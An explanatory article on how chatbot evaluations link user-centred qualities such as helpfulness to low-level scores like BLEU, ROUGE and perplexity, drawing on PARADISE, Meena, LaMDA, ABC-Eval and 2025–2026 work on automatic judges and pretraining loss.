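# How chatbot evaluations relate user-centred quality to low-level metrics

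## What user-centred and low-level measures are

Developers evaluate chatbots to compare versions of a product, researchers to compare methods, and organisations such as hospitals and shops to decide whether to offer one to the public. Some evaluations judge qualities that matter to users, such as helpfulness, clarity and trustworthiness. Others use narrow scores that a computer can calculate in seconds, such as the number of phrases a reply shares with a reference answer. Evaluators often draw conclusions about the broad qualities from the narrow scores, which is justified only if the two are correlated.

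User-centred and low-level measures need not agree. Suppose someone took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets an hour ago, still has a headache, and asks a chatbot whether to take two more. The chatbot replies that paracetamol is a common painkiller, that adults can take one or two tablets every four to six hours, and that the limit is eight tablets in 24 hours. A fact-checker would find no error. BLEU, which counts the short runs of words a text shares with a reference text, would be fairly high, because a pharmacist's answer would contain many of the same phrases. Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a language model is about each next word, would be low (which is good), because sentences like these are common on medicine packets. But a pharmacist would have begun with "No, wait another three hours", and the chatbot never says this. A rater judging helpfulness would mark the reply down. A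 tired reader may remember only the eight-tablet limit and take two more, in which case a record of what users did next would look worse than any of the other scores.

The fact-checker, the software and the rater measured different things, and none of them made a scoring error. The field has terms to distinguish what they measured.

A dimension is a quality that an evaluator wants to assess in a chatbot. A metric is a procedure that produces a number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for comparing models under the same conditions. A dimension is user-centred when its definition refers to what the chatbot does for the user. The clearest example is helpfulness, meaning how far a response serves what the user is trying to do. A low-level metric is a specific score at the bottom of an evaluation scheme, which the scheme's designers offer as evidence for a broader dimension.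 "Low-level" describes the score's place in the scheme, so a person's rating and a word count can both be low-level metrics. Wahde and Virgolin (2022), in *Conversational Agents*, use the phrase more narrowly, for language-processing scores such as BLEU. They place the quality of the interaction, which in their view requires human judgement, above these scores, and the effects on society above that.

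Linking a metric to a dimension requires an argument, and the terms for that argument come from psychology. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023), a review of 122 studies, borrows two of them. A construct is an abstract quality that cannot be measured directly, and to operationalise it is to define it in a measurable way. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. Braggaar and colleagues point out that several metrics may each measure a different part of a construct, and that all of them may miss some of it. In the paracetamol case, the fact-check measures one part of helpfulness, but none of the automatic scores measures whether the reply answered the question.

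*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, divides the same argument into a phenomenon (what the benchmark is meant to measure), a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. Validity can fail because the task represents the phenomenon poorly or because the metric measures performance on the task poorly. Of the articles in the review, 78.2% defined their phenomenon, but fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

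### Three distinctions that often get run together

An intrinsic metric comes from the model or its text alone, and perplexity and BLEU are the usual examples. An extrinsic metric depends on users, human judges or a real task. Independently of this distinction, a metric is automatic or human depending on who or what produces the number. Either kind can cover a single response or a whole session.

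| Score | What it depends on | Who produces it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU against a reference reply | Text alone (intrinsic) | Software | One response |
| Count of repeated phrases in a transcript | Text alone (intrinsic) | Software | Whole session |
| Annotator's rating of a reply's relevance | Human judge (extrinsic) | Person | One response |
| Log of whether a ticket booking went through | Real task (extrinsic) | Software | Whole session |
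| Satisfaction questionnaire after the chat | User (extrinsic) | Person | Whole session |

The booking log is an extrinsic measure, and arguably closer to what the user cares about than any rating, but it contains nobody's opinion. *Foundation Metrics for Evaluating Effectiveness of Healthcare Conversations Powered by Generative AI* (2023), which arranges low-level metrics under user-centred headings, describes extrinsic metrics as ones gathered subjectively and with human participation. That definition excludes the booking log. Braggaar and colleagues don't equate extrinsic with human, and they class some human-rated measures as intrinsic because the raters judge the text rather than its effect. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025), a survey of medical chatbots, lists conciseness as an extrinsic metric, although a short script could count words and repetitions. Readers therefore have to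 check what each paper means by "extrinsic".

The confusion arises partly because different disciplines study different qualities. According to van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2025), in *Measure only what is measurable*, researchers in natural language processing mostly study intrinsic qualities such as coherence and correctness, while communication researchers study extrinsic ones such as customer satisfaction, attitude to the brand and willingness to buy. When language-processing researchers use human raters, they often show paid crowd workers one response at a time. This is human evaluation, but it involves no users or sessions. The question "Do you want to go from Trento to Milan?" seems sensible to someone who sees it alone, but much less so to a caller who has already answered four like it.

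### Correlation across models and across answers

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. R squared (R²) is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a fitted formula accounts for, so an R² of 0.5 leaves half of the variation unexplained.

People usually defend a low-level metric by showing that it correlates with human ratings, but the correlation can depend on whether they compare model averages or individual answers. Suppose three models average 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on a word-overlap score, and users give their answers average ratings of 2, 3 and 4 out of 5. Across the models, the correlation is perfect. But half of the best model's answers might score 0.5 on overlap and get a 3 from users, while the other half score 0.3 and get a 5. That model's averages are still 0.4 and 4, but users rate its answers with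 more overlap lower.

This can happen because averaging over many answers reduces the effect of each answer's peculiarities, and because a better-trained model tends to improve in many ways at once, which raises the averages of both measures even if they don't correlate across individual answers. A correlation across models therefore supports using the metric to choose among similar models, but not to pick the better of two draft replies, flag bad answers in a live service, or train a model to increase its score. Wahde and Virgolin report that human ratings of Google's Meena chatbot correlated well with perplexity, but which of these uses that result supports depends on whether each data point was a model or an answer.

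### The names of the criteria

All such comparisons use human ratings as the standard, but one problem with these ratings is that studies don't consistently name what people are rating. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, reviewed 105 papers from six language-processing conferences between 2016 and 2020, all of which used people to judge chatbots built for open-ended conversation. They found more than 27 criteria, and only a few papers used exactly the same ones. Overall quality was the most common, used in 40 papers, followed by fluency (34), relevance (29), informativeness (26) and coherence (18). Fewer papers used criteria closer to the user's experience, such as engagingness (11), interestingness (9) and empathy (6), and only one used adequacy.

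Liang and Li sorted the criteria by definition into seven groups: writing quality, flow of the dialogue, amount of detail, general impression, the experience of talking to the system, emotion, and other criteria. They found that nearly half of the papers that reported fluency had actually measured grammaticality or naturalness, and half of those that reported coherence had measured relevance, consistency or whether the system kept track of context. Some papers gave no definition. Teaching materials describe fluency as ease of expression, with small mistakes allowed, whereas chatbot papers tended to define it as grammatical correctness, so a lively reply with one grammatical mistake counts as fluent under the first definition but not the second. Braggaar and colleagues describe the same problem in task-oriented systems, where authors use several names for the same construct and the same name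 for different constructs.

Liang and Li propose readability, relevance, consistency, informativeness and naturalness as five standard criteria. They chose these to suit the most popular kind of study, in which a worker reads a conversation between two people and rates one machine-written reply to it. This ruled out engagingness and interestingness, which nobody can judge from a single reply. They left out empathy because only papers on emotional chatbots used it. Helpfulness is also missing, which is partly justified because these chatbots had no task to help with.

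Loose names cause problems when researchers pool data. In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) added two older collections to get more examples for training programs that predict human ratings of whole conversations. They matched the labels by hand, changing "likeable" in the older data to "empathy", "consistent" to "trust", and "error recovery" to "skill". Each match is defensible as a stopgap, but a chatbot can be consistent without being trustworthy, so the "trust" scores from a program trained on these labels will be predictions of consistency.

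### PARADISE, a mapping fitted to users

An evaluator with several low-level scores needs a mapping, which is a rule that turns those scores into a value for the user-centred dimension of interest. A designer can set the rule directly, for instance by deciding that accuracy counts for half, or fit it by collecting users' ratings and finding the weights that best reproduce those ratings.

The best-known fitted mapping is PARADISE (Paradigm for Dialogue System Evaluation), which a group at AT&T Labs published in 1997 for systems that people talked to aloud. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, started from a comparison that earlier researchers had been unable to settle. Two programs gave out train times. Program A asked the caller to confirm each detail, yes or no. Program B slipped its understanding into the next question ("At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Milano?")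 and left the caller to object. A succeeded more often, and its conversations ran about twice as long. Nobody could say which difference mattered more. Walker and colleagues proposed to let users settle it indirectly, by asking how satisfied they were and then computing how much success and effort had each contributed to the answer. Their formula is

Performance = α · N(κ) − Σ wᵢ · N(cᵢ)

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is task success, each cᵢ is a cost of the conversation, α and the wᵢ are weights, and N puts everything on a common scale.

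To measure success, the evaluator writes down the facts that the caller and the program have to exchange. For a train enquiry these are the departure city, the arrival city, the part of the day and the departure time. After the conversation the evaluator compares the values that came out with the correct ones. Raw agreement would flatter a program with an easy task, since one that only has to tell morning from evening will be right half the time by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

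κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the observed rate of agreement, and P(E) is the rate expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. In the paper's illustration, A agrees with the key 79.5% of the time and B 59%. Chance agreement is 7.9%, so κ is 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B.

A cost is anything in a conversation that should be small, such as the number of utterances, the time taken, or the number of repairs (utterances used to clear up a misunderstanding). In the paper's sample dialogues, A takes 23 utterances, ten of them repairs. B takes ten utterances, including one correction that counts as half a repair because it also supplies new information.

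A conversation can have dozens of utterances, while κ is at most 1, so the weights would mean little without a common scale. N provides one by subtracting the average from each value and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. With an average of 38.6 utterances and a standard deviation of 18.9, a conversation of 23 utterances gets a value of −0.83, meaning it is somewhat shorter than usual. The weights are then calculated with linear regression, a standard method for finding the weighted sum that comes closest to a set of observed values.

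Walker and colleagues' own fit was

Performance = 0.40 · N(κ) − 0.78 · N(repairs)

and it accounted for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. That figure needs a warning label, because the data were hypothetical. Walker and colleagues made up sixteen users, eight per program, to show how the method works, and they say so plainly. The number of utterances fell out of the formula, in part because it was nearly redundant with the number of repairs (the two correlated at 0.91). B came out ahead, at 0.44 against −0.44, in spite of its lower task success, though with so few users the difference was no more than a trend.

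As a smaller, invented example, suppose α, the weight on success, is 0.4 and the only cost is the number of turns, with a weight of 0.3. System A's success and number of turns are both one standard deviation above average, so it scores 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.1. System B has average success and a number of turns one standard deviation below average, so it scores 0.4 × 0 − 0.3 × (−1) = 0.3. B scores higher even though it completes the task less often. The systems would tie if α were 0.6, and A would score higher if α were above that. The ranking therefore depends on α, which is derived from users' reported satisfaction.

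### What a fitted mapping takes for granted

Walker and colleagues observe that once the weights exist, the formula predicts satisfaction from a conversation's measurements, so nobody has to collect ratings any more. This convenience depends on satisfaction being the right thing to predict. People fill in the questionnaire when the conversation ends, before a wrong departure time has caused them any trouble. In *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) give more reasons to doubt users' ratings. Users in laboratory studies forget what the task required and so misjudge whether the system managed it, and they interpret the same question differently. Optional feedback probably comes more from users who had a good experience.

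The measures that PARADISE counts against a system also need to reflect something bad for the user. PARADISE treats a long conversation as a burden, which suits a train enquiry. The Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for systems that chat about everyday topics, treated a high number of utterances as a sign of engagement, as Wahde and Virgolin describe. Whether a long conversation is good or bad depends on what the user came for, and a general-purpose chatbot serves both kinds of user.

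Walker and colleagues urged caution about applying the weights to new systems and new users, and a follow-up study in 2000 supported that caution. It used 544 dialogues between real people and three voice systems, one for email, one for dialling and messaging, and one for train times. Deriu and colleagues report that a formula fitted to 90% of the dialogues reached an R² of 0.47 on those and 0.50 on the remaining tenth, which is well below the 0.92 for the made-up data but still useful. The weights carried over better to new systems than to new users. Weights from the email system gave an R² of 0.55 on the train system and 0.36 on the dialling system, while weights from novices gave only 0.04 for experienced users of the dialling system.

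Later work found that PARADISE also predicted individual users poorly, though it could work for groups. In one experiment that Deriu and colleagues describe, researchers applied a PARADISE model to simulated users of a smart-home system and correctly concluded that younger people would rate the system higher than older people, even though the simulation was rather bad at predicting a user's next action. This difference between groups and individual users resembles the one between models and single answers.

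*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes PARADISE as mainly a reference point for newer techniques, since sophisticated chatbots had become too complex for it. Its component measures are still used, but without the regression meant to estimate how much of one a user would trade for another. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue*, for example, lists the task success rate and the average number of turns as basic metrics, with fewer turns typically signifying higher efficiency.

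Further attempts to predict satisfaction have had mixed results. Deriu and colleagues report that one model, given short sequences of conversational moves, predicted task success with 94.7% accuracy and the overall rating of the dialogue with 34.4%. In another study, experts and users both rated conversations exchange by exchange. Automatically logged features predicted the experts' ratings with a correlation of 0.856 and the users' ratings with 0.668. Deriu and colleagues argue from the agreement between experts and users (0.66) that experts can stand in for users. That seems a little generous, since the users' ratings matter more and were harder to predict.

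Newer language technology has not solved the problem. For a 2025 contest, Elizabeth and colleagues tried to predict ratings on ten dimensions, including empathy and trust. When they asked a language model for scores, these correlated only modestly with human ratings. Models they trained for the task did well on some dimensions during development but worse on the test conversations, where some of the rating scales had changed from 0–100 to 1–10. None of their four systems beat the organisers' baseline on average. The contest allowed only models with under 13 billion parameters, so it does not show what the largest ones could do. It also ranked entries by the absolute size of the correlation, so on any one dimension a program that ranked the conversations in exactly reverse order would have scored as well as one that ranked them correctly.

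Van Miltenburg and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether a conversation contains the information needed to predict the user's opinion. A customer who presses three buttons and leaves, for example, shows no pleasure or annoyance that a model could detect. Predicting users' opinions from their conversations has been a goal since PARADISE, and according to van Miltenburg and colleagues, researchers have mostly assumed that it is possible. They suggest that each metric should have minimum requirements for how rich a conversation must be, much like system requirements for software, and that evaluators should go back to questionnaires when a chat falls short.

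## Meena and LaMDA: does a low-level score predict human ratings?

Asking users takes time, and a team training a language model may want to compare dozens of versions in a week. Developers therefore rely on intrinsic metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and perplexity, which software can compute overnight without users. Two well-known papers seem to disagree on whether such scores predict how people rate a chatbot's replies. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) found that BLEU and ROUGE tracked human ratings weakly or not at all. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) found that perplexity tracked them almost perfectly for Meena, a Google chatbot. Both findings can be right because the metrics work differently and the two teams plotted different things.

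### How BLEU, ROUGE and perplexity work

Machine-translation researchers devised BLEU in 2002. It compares a candidate text, which the machine wrote, with a reference text, which a person wrote. The program counts how many of the candidate's words also occur in the reference and divides by the number of words in the candidate. (A word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" doesn't help.) It then does the same for runs of two, three and four words, multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root. Finally, it lowers the score if the candidate is shorter than the reference, because otherwise a small scrap of the reference could get full marks. In symbols,

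BLEU-4 = b · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

where pₙ is the fraction of n-word runs that match, and b is the brevity penalty, which is 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the reference. Because the formula multiplies the fractions, a single zero makes the whole score zero. Many programs avoid this by smoothing, which means replacing zero counts with small positive numbers.

ROUGE is a family of similar scores, first used to evaluate summaries. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the length of that series divided by the length of the candidate, and recall is the length of the series divided by the length of the reference. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low.

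Perplexity doesn't involve a candidate text. The evaluator takes something people wrote, which the model did not see in training, and runs the model through it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token the model assigns a probability to everything that might come next, and the evaluator records the probability of the token that did come next. Then

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ)

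where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability recorded for each. If a three-token text gets probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, which means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. The quantity inside the brackets is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss, and it is what training a language model normally reduces, so developers get it almost for free. Comparisons between models are fair only if both models face the same text, cut into tokens in the same way.

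### A true sentence that scores 0 and a false one that scores 0.76

*Foundation Metrics for Evaluating Effectiveness of Healthcare Conversations Powered by Generative AI* illustrates the weakness of overlap scores with two sentences about heart health that have similar meanings. One reads "Regular exercise and a balanced diet are important for maintaining good cardiovascular health." The other begins "Engaging in regular physical activity and adopting a well-balanced diet" and ends "is crucial for promoting optimal cardiovascular well-being." The paper reports scores of 0.39 for BLEU and 0.13 for ROUGE for this pair.

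The calculation is short enough to redo by hand. It uses the first sentence as the reference, ignores capitals and punctuation, and splits hyphenated words in two. The reference then has 13 words and the paraphrase has 19. They share seven words ("regular", "and", "a", "balanced", "diet", "for" and "cardiovascular"), one two-word run ("balanced diet") and no run of three or more words. For comparison, another version copies the reference but changes "important" to "unimportant", which makes the sentence false.

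| | True paraphrase | False copy |
|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 7 of 19 | 12 of 13 |
| Two-word runs | 1 of 18 | 10 of 12 |
| Three-word runs | 0 of 17 | 8 of 11 |
| Four-word runs | 0 of 16 | 6 of 10 |
| BLEU-4, unsmoothed | 0 | 0.76 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 | 0.92 |

These numbers differ from the published ones because the scores depend on settings that the paper doesn't give, such as the longest run of words counted, the smoothing and the treatment of hyphens. One way to get 0.39 is to count single words only, keep hyphenated words whole and treat the full stop as a word. The sentences then share six words and the full stop, so 7 of the paraphrase's 18 tokens match, but it is only a guess that the paper used these settings.

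The paper's example shows only a sound answer with a low score, but the paper concludes from it that an inaccurate answer could get a high score. Showing that takes an example like the "unimportant" sentence. Wahde and Virgolin make a similar point about word error rate, which counts the changes needed to turn a speech recogniser's transcript into what the speaker said. Dropping the word "not" counts as only one change, even though it can reverse the meaning.

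### Overlap scores and ratings of single replies

Word overlap works tolerably on average for translation, where the source text fixes most of what the output should say, but a conversation leaves far more open. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone suggests going to see a film, and the recorded reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The candidate reply "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" is just as reasonable but has a BLEU score of 0.

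To see how much this matters in practice, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation came with five possible replies: three chosen or written by different programs, one written by a person, and one drawn at random from elsewhere in the data. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5, and the team dropped two whose ratings agreed poorly with the rest.

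On the Twitter replies, the overlap score that correlated best with the ratings was BLEU-2, which matches runs of at most two words. Its correlation was 0.39, so it accounted for about 15% of the variation in the ratings. ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.10. On the Ubuntu replies, Liu and colleagues couldn't distinguish any automatic score's correlation from zero. Noisy ratings can't explain these weak correlations, because when the team split the volunteers into two random groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95.

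Even the 0.39 depended largely on punctuation and very common words, which carry little meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed them, it fell to 0.13. BLEU-4, the usual version, was nearly useless on single replies because only four of them scored above one billionth, and smoothing caused most of the differences between the rest.

The team also tried scores that compare the meanings of words, estimated from the words that appear near them in a large body of text, but these did no better. In one Twitter exchange, a person who had "never felt more sad" offered to explain why, and a program replied that it was "just so happy" for them. Volunteers rated the reply low, but its meaning-based scores were high, possibly because "happy" counts as similar to "welcome", a word in the real reply.

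The study was small, with a single reference reply for each conversation, and Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to do better where a system only has to put a fixed message into words. They also noticed that the meaning-based scores separated newer programs from simple ones quite clearly, so anyone who looked only at averages for whole programs might have wrongly concluded that the scores worked.

### Meena, where perplexity did predict the ratings

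Google trained Meena, a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. The only training objective was to lower perplexity. Adiwardana and colleagues wanted to know whether lower perplexity also meant better conversation, so they needed a human rating that crowd workers could apply consistently.

To evaluate Meena, crowd workers answered up to two yes-or-no questions about each reply. The first was whether the reply made sense in context, and workers answered no if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of place or factually wrong. If the reply made sense, they then judged whether it was specific. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks. An answer that mentions Roger Federer would be specific. A chatbot's sensibleness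 and specificity scores are the percentages of its replies that pass each test, and their average is the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA).

The second question was necessary because evasive chatbots do well on the first. The team built a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Workers called 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for Microsoft's chatbot DialoGPT. None of the program's replies was specific, so its SSA was 35%, below DialoGPT's 51%.

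Workers rated replies both to a fixed set of 1,477 short conversations and in live chats of 14 to 28 turns on any subject. In the live chats, people scored an SSA of 86%, the basic version of Meena 72%, the older chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot 56% each, DialoGPT 48%, and XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, 31%. XiaoIce's score is somewhat suspect. Its makers designed it to keep people coming back over months, the test used a limited version, and SSA doesn't measure empathy or personality, which volunteers who talked to it said it showed.

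To compare ratings with perplexity, the team trained many versions of Meena on the same data, varying the number of layers and the length of training, among other things. Versions with lower perplexity got higher ratings. In live chats, R² between perplexity and SSA was 0.93. On the fixed conversations, it was 0.93 for sensibleness and 0.94 for specificity. The result surprised Adiwardana and colleagues, given the earlier work on BLEU. They suggested that human-level SSA might be within reach if perplexity kept falling, but added that the trend might not continue.

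### Why the two findings are compatible

Liu and colleagues had left perplexity out of their study because it doesn't give a score for each reply and can't be computed for programs that pick ready-made replies. The two papers therefore tested different scores. BLEU compares a reply with one of the many things a person might have said. Perplexity depends on how much probability the model gave to what a person did say, and a model can spread its probability over many good replies. To score well over thousands of conversations, a model must capture much of what makes sense in context.

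Another difference is that each point in Google's graphs is a version of Meena, averaged over at least 700 replies, while each point in Liu and colleagues' graphs is a single reply. The versions of Meena shared training data and a method of choosing what to say, so they differed in little except how well the network had learned. Google's result therefore supports using perplexity to choose among versions of Meena, but not to rank chatbots of different designs or pick the better of two replies.

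Other experiments in the Google paper suggest that a model's own probabilities are a poor guide to which reply is better. To answer a message, Meena generated 20 candidates at random and sent the most probable one. When the team raised the number of candidates to 400, the chosen replies were more probable but less sensible. A more systematic search for probable answers to "Why do you like the ocean?" produced "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean."

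Perplexity also doesn't measure the effect of changes made after training. About a third of the live chats with the basic Meena contained repetition towards the end. In one, it kept telling an increasingly upset user that it would love to go to Japan. The team changed how the program sampled its words, which raised SSA from 72% to 74%, and then added a handwritten rule to discard candidate replies that repeated an earlier turn, which raised it to 79%. Together, these changes closed half of the original gap between Meena and people without altering the network or its perplexity.

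### LaMDA and the dimensions that scale did not improve

With LaMDA, its next chatbot, Google tested how far a better predictor of text could go. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) also added interestingness to the existing measures of sensibleness and specificity, because a reply can be sensible and specific but dull. Their example is the advice to throw a ball by picking it up and then throwing it. They called the average of the three scores "quality", and scored safety and groundedness separately because a charming reply can still be harmful or false.

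Two of the new scores, groundedness and informativeness, differ only in their denominator. Both count the replies whose claims about the outside world are supported by a source. Groundedness divides that count by the number of replies that make such claims, while informativeness divides it by the total number of replies. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies, of which 40 make such claims and 30 of those are supported. Its groundedness is 75% and its informativeness is 30%. If only five replies made claims, all supported, its groundedness would be 100% and its informativeness 5%. A grounded claim can still be false, since the source can be wrong.

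Thoppilan and colleagues compared models of 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning. Pre-training taught the models to predict text, and fine-tuning trained them further on a much smaller set of examples from crowd workers. For helpfulness and role consistency, they compared models with and without fine-tuning but did not compare different sizes.

| Dimension | What raters checked | Effect of size alone | Effect of fine-tuning |
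|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Is the reply sensible, specific and interesting? | Improved | Improved further |
| Safety | Does it avoid breaking Google's safety objectives? | Little change | Improved, but still well below people |
| Groundedness | Does a known source support its factual claims? | Improved | Improved further, to 73.2% |
| Informativeness | Does it contain supported facts at all? | Improved | Improved further |
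| Helpfulness | Is it correct, and does the user find it useful? | Sizes not compared | From 18% to 65% in one role, 31% to 57% in another |
| Role consistency | Would someone in this role say it? | Sizes not compared | From 85% to 91%, and 84% to 89% |

The safety result is what one would expect from the training objective. A model that lowers its perplexity gets better at predicting its training data, which includes insults and bad advice. Groundedness did improve with size, perhaps because a larger network can memorise more obscure facts. But a model that has only learned what people tend to write can also produce fluent but false statements. When one of the researchers asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's first draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, whose career was over before Gascoigne's first solo exhibition.

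For safety, the network learned during fine-tuning to predict the crowd workers' ratings. It discarded drafts that it predicted they would call unsafe and ranked the rest using a formula that the designers set by hand, which gave sensibleness three times the weight of specificity or interestingness. For groundedness, the network learned to query a search system, a calculator and a translator, and to rewrite its draft using the results. After two searches, it replaced the claim about Miró with one about Gascoigne's training in Japanese flower arrangement and included a link to the source.

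Helpfulness comes closest to a user-centred dimension in this scheme, because a reply counted as helpful only if its information was correct and the user found it useful. The team tested it by having the chatbot recommend music and play the part of Mount Everest for people who wanted to learn about the mountain. Without fine-tuning, 85% of the Everest replies were in character but only 18% were helpful. For example, when asked how tall it was, the chatbot replied, "You are probably not worthy of such information yet." With fine-tuning, helpfulness rose to 65%. Much of the remaining shortfall came from poor groundedness, since about 30% of the Everest replies contained facts that raters couldn't trace to a known source.

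Some of the narrower scores are relevant to helpfulness, but the experiment can't show how much each contributes because fine-tuning raised all of them together. The human scores are also a limited comparison because they came from crowd workers with little training and no incentive to write well, which may be why LaMDA beat people on interestingness. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that the safety score didn't cover slower effects, such as users coming to depend on the chatbot.

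### Counting what a chatbot does

Having people count specific chatbot behaviours can be less vague than asking them to rate "quality" and more relevant than counting words. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) presents a method of this kind called ABC-Eval. It has 16 labels for behaviours such as ignoring what the user just said, contradicting itself and reacting appropriately to someone's emotions. Trained annotators decide whether each label applies to each reply in a conversation, and the metric is the share of replies with that label.

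The test used 400 conversations of about 30 turns between undergraduates and four chatbots. After each conversation, the student rated its quality from 1 to 5. Other people then applied the behaviour labels to the same transcripts, rated each reply from 1 to 5, rated each whole conversation from 1 to 5, and chose the better of two conversations. The ratings and choices covered eight dimensions, including relevance, consistency and engagingness. Finch and colleagues then used regression, as PARADISE had, to see which of the four sets of measurements best accounted for the students' ratings.

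The behaviour labels did best overall. They also overlapped less than ratings of whole conversations, where a rater who likes a chatbot may rate it highly on everything. The labels most closely related to the students' ratings concerned relevance, consistency, emotional understanding and violations of common sense. Labels for correct and incorrect use of facts were poor predictors. This suggests that students' enjoyment of a chat is not a reliable sign of groundedness, though the students were chatting idly and would probably have cared more about facts if they had been asking about medication.

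Counts were also better at telling chatbots apart. With the same number of conversations, the count of self-contradictions showed significant differences in five of the six pairings of the four chatbots. Consistency ratings showed significant differences in two pairings, whether annotators rated single replies or whole conversations, and side-by-side comparison did so in one. A count is also more useful to developers, because if a chatbot contradicts itself in 5% of its replies, they have a specific fault to look for.

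However, applying the final set of labels took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for rating the conversation as a whole. Finch and colleagues recommend using the quicker ratings to measure overall quality and adding the label counts to find particular strengths and weaknesses. They tested only four chatbots, all from 2021 or earlier, with one group of annotators. Errors that were common then, such as the violations of common sense in 15–20% of replies, may explain less of what users think of a current model.

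### Automatic judges in 2025

Evaluators now often ask a language model to do the rating. In principle this combines the speed of BLEU with a person's grasp of context. For the 2025 contest, a track of the twelfth Dialogue System Technology Challenge, Elizabeth and colleagues tried both this approach and smaller programs that they trained on people's ratings. The table gives the correlations on the test conversations for the organisers' baseline, which was a prompted language model with 8 billion parameters, and for three of the team's systems. (The fourth was a mixture of two of the others.)

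| Dimension | Baseline | Prompted models | Regression | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Trust | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Skill | −0.10 | −0.22 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Talent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Relevance | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.28 |
| Non-repetition | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Proactivity | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
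| Curiosity | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 | −0.17 |

The baseline did best on non-repetition, which is visible in the transcript, and on overall quality. It had almost no success with empathy or trust. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. With 120 test conversations, not all rated on every dimension, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.18 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. None of the systems reached that on empathy.

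The contest's measure ignored the sign of each correlation, and by that measure the baseline averaged 0.17 and the team's systems 0.14 or 0.15. With the signs kept, the regression system averaged 0.13, the baseline 0.12, the prompted models 0.06 and the classifier 0.01. The regression system's correlation for relevance fell from 0.79 during development to −0.10 on the test conversations.

The human ratings are part of the problem. Only one person rated each conversation, and Elizabeth and colleagues suspect that annotators and models understood some of the dimensions differently. It's therefore hard to know how closely even a perfect judge would match these ratings. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, could show that their volunteers agreed with one another.

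### What a falling loss indicates

Perplexity has become popular again for a different purpose. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common measure of progress that developers could use to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He argued that the many techniques built around modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. To support the proposal, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models, which have had only pre-training.

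*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 over this range. These numbers can't be compared with Meena's 10.2 because the test text is different. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe OpenAI's test text as a fixed set of material from its own code, held out of training. They calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence that pre-training still yields gains.

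In OpenAI's series, as with Meena, each data point is a model, and all the models come from one developer. But Google plotted perplexity against people's ratings of conversations, while OpenAI's series shows how well models predict code. That is evidence about general capability, and LaMDA's safety scores are a reason not to assume that a more capable model is also safer, kinder or clearer.

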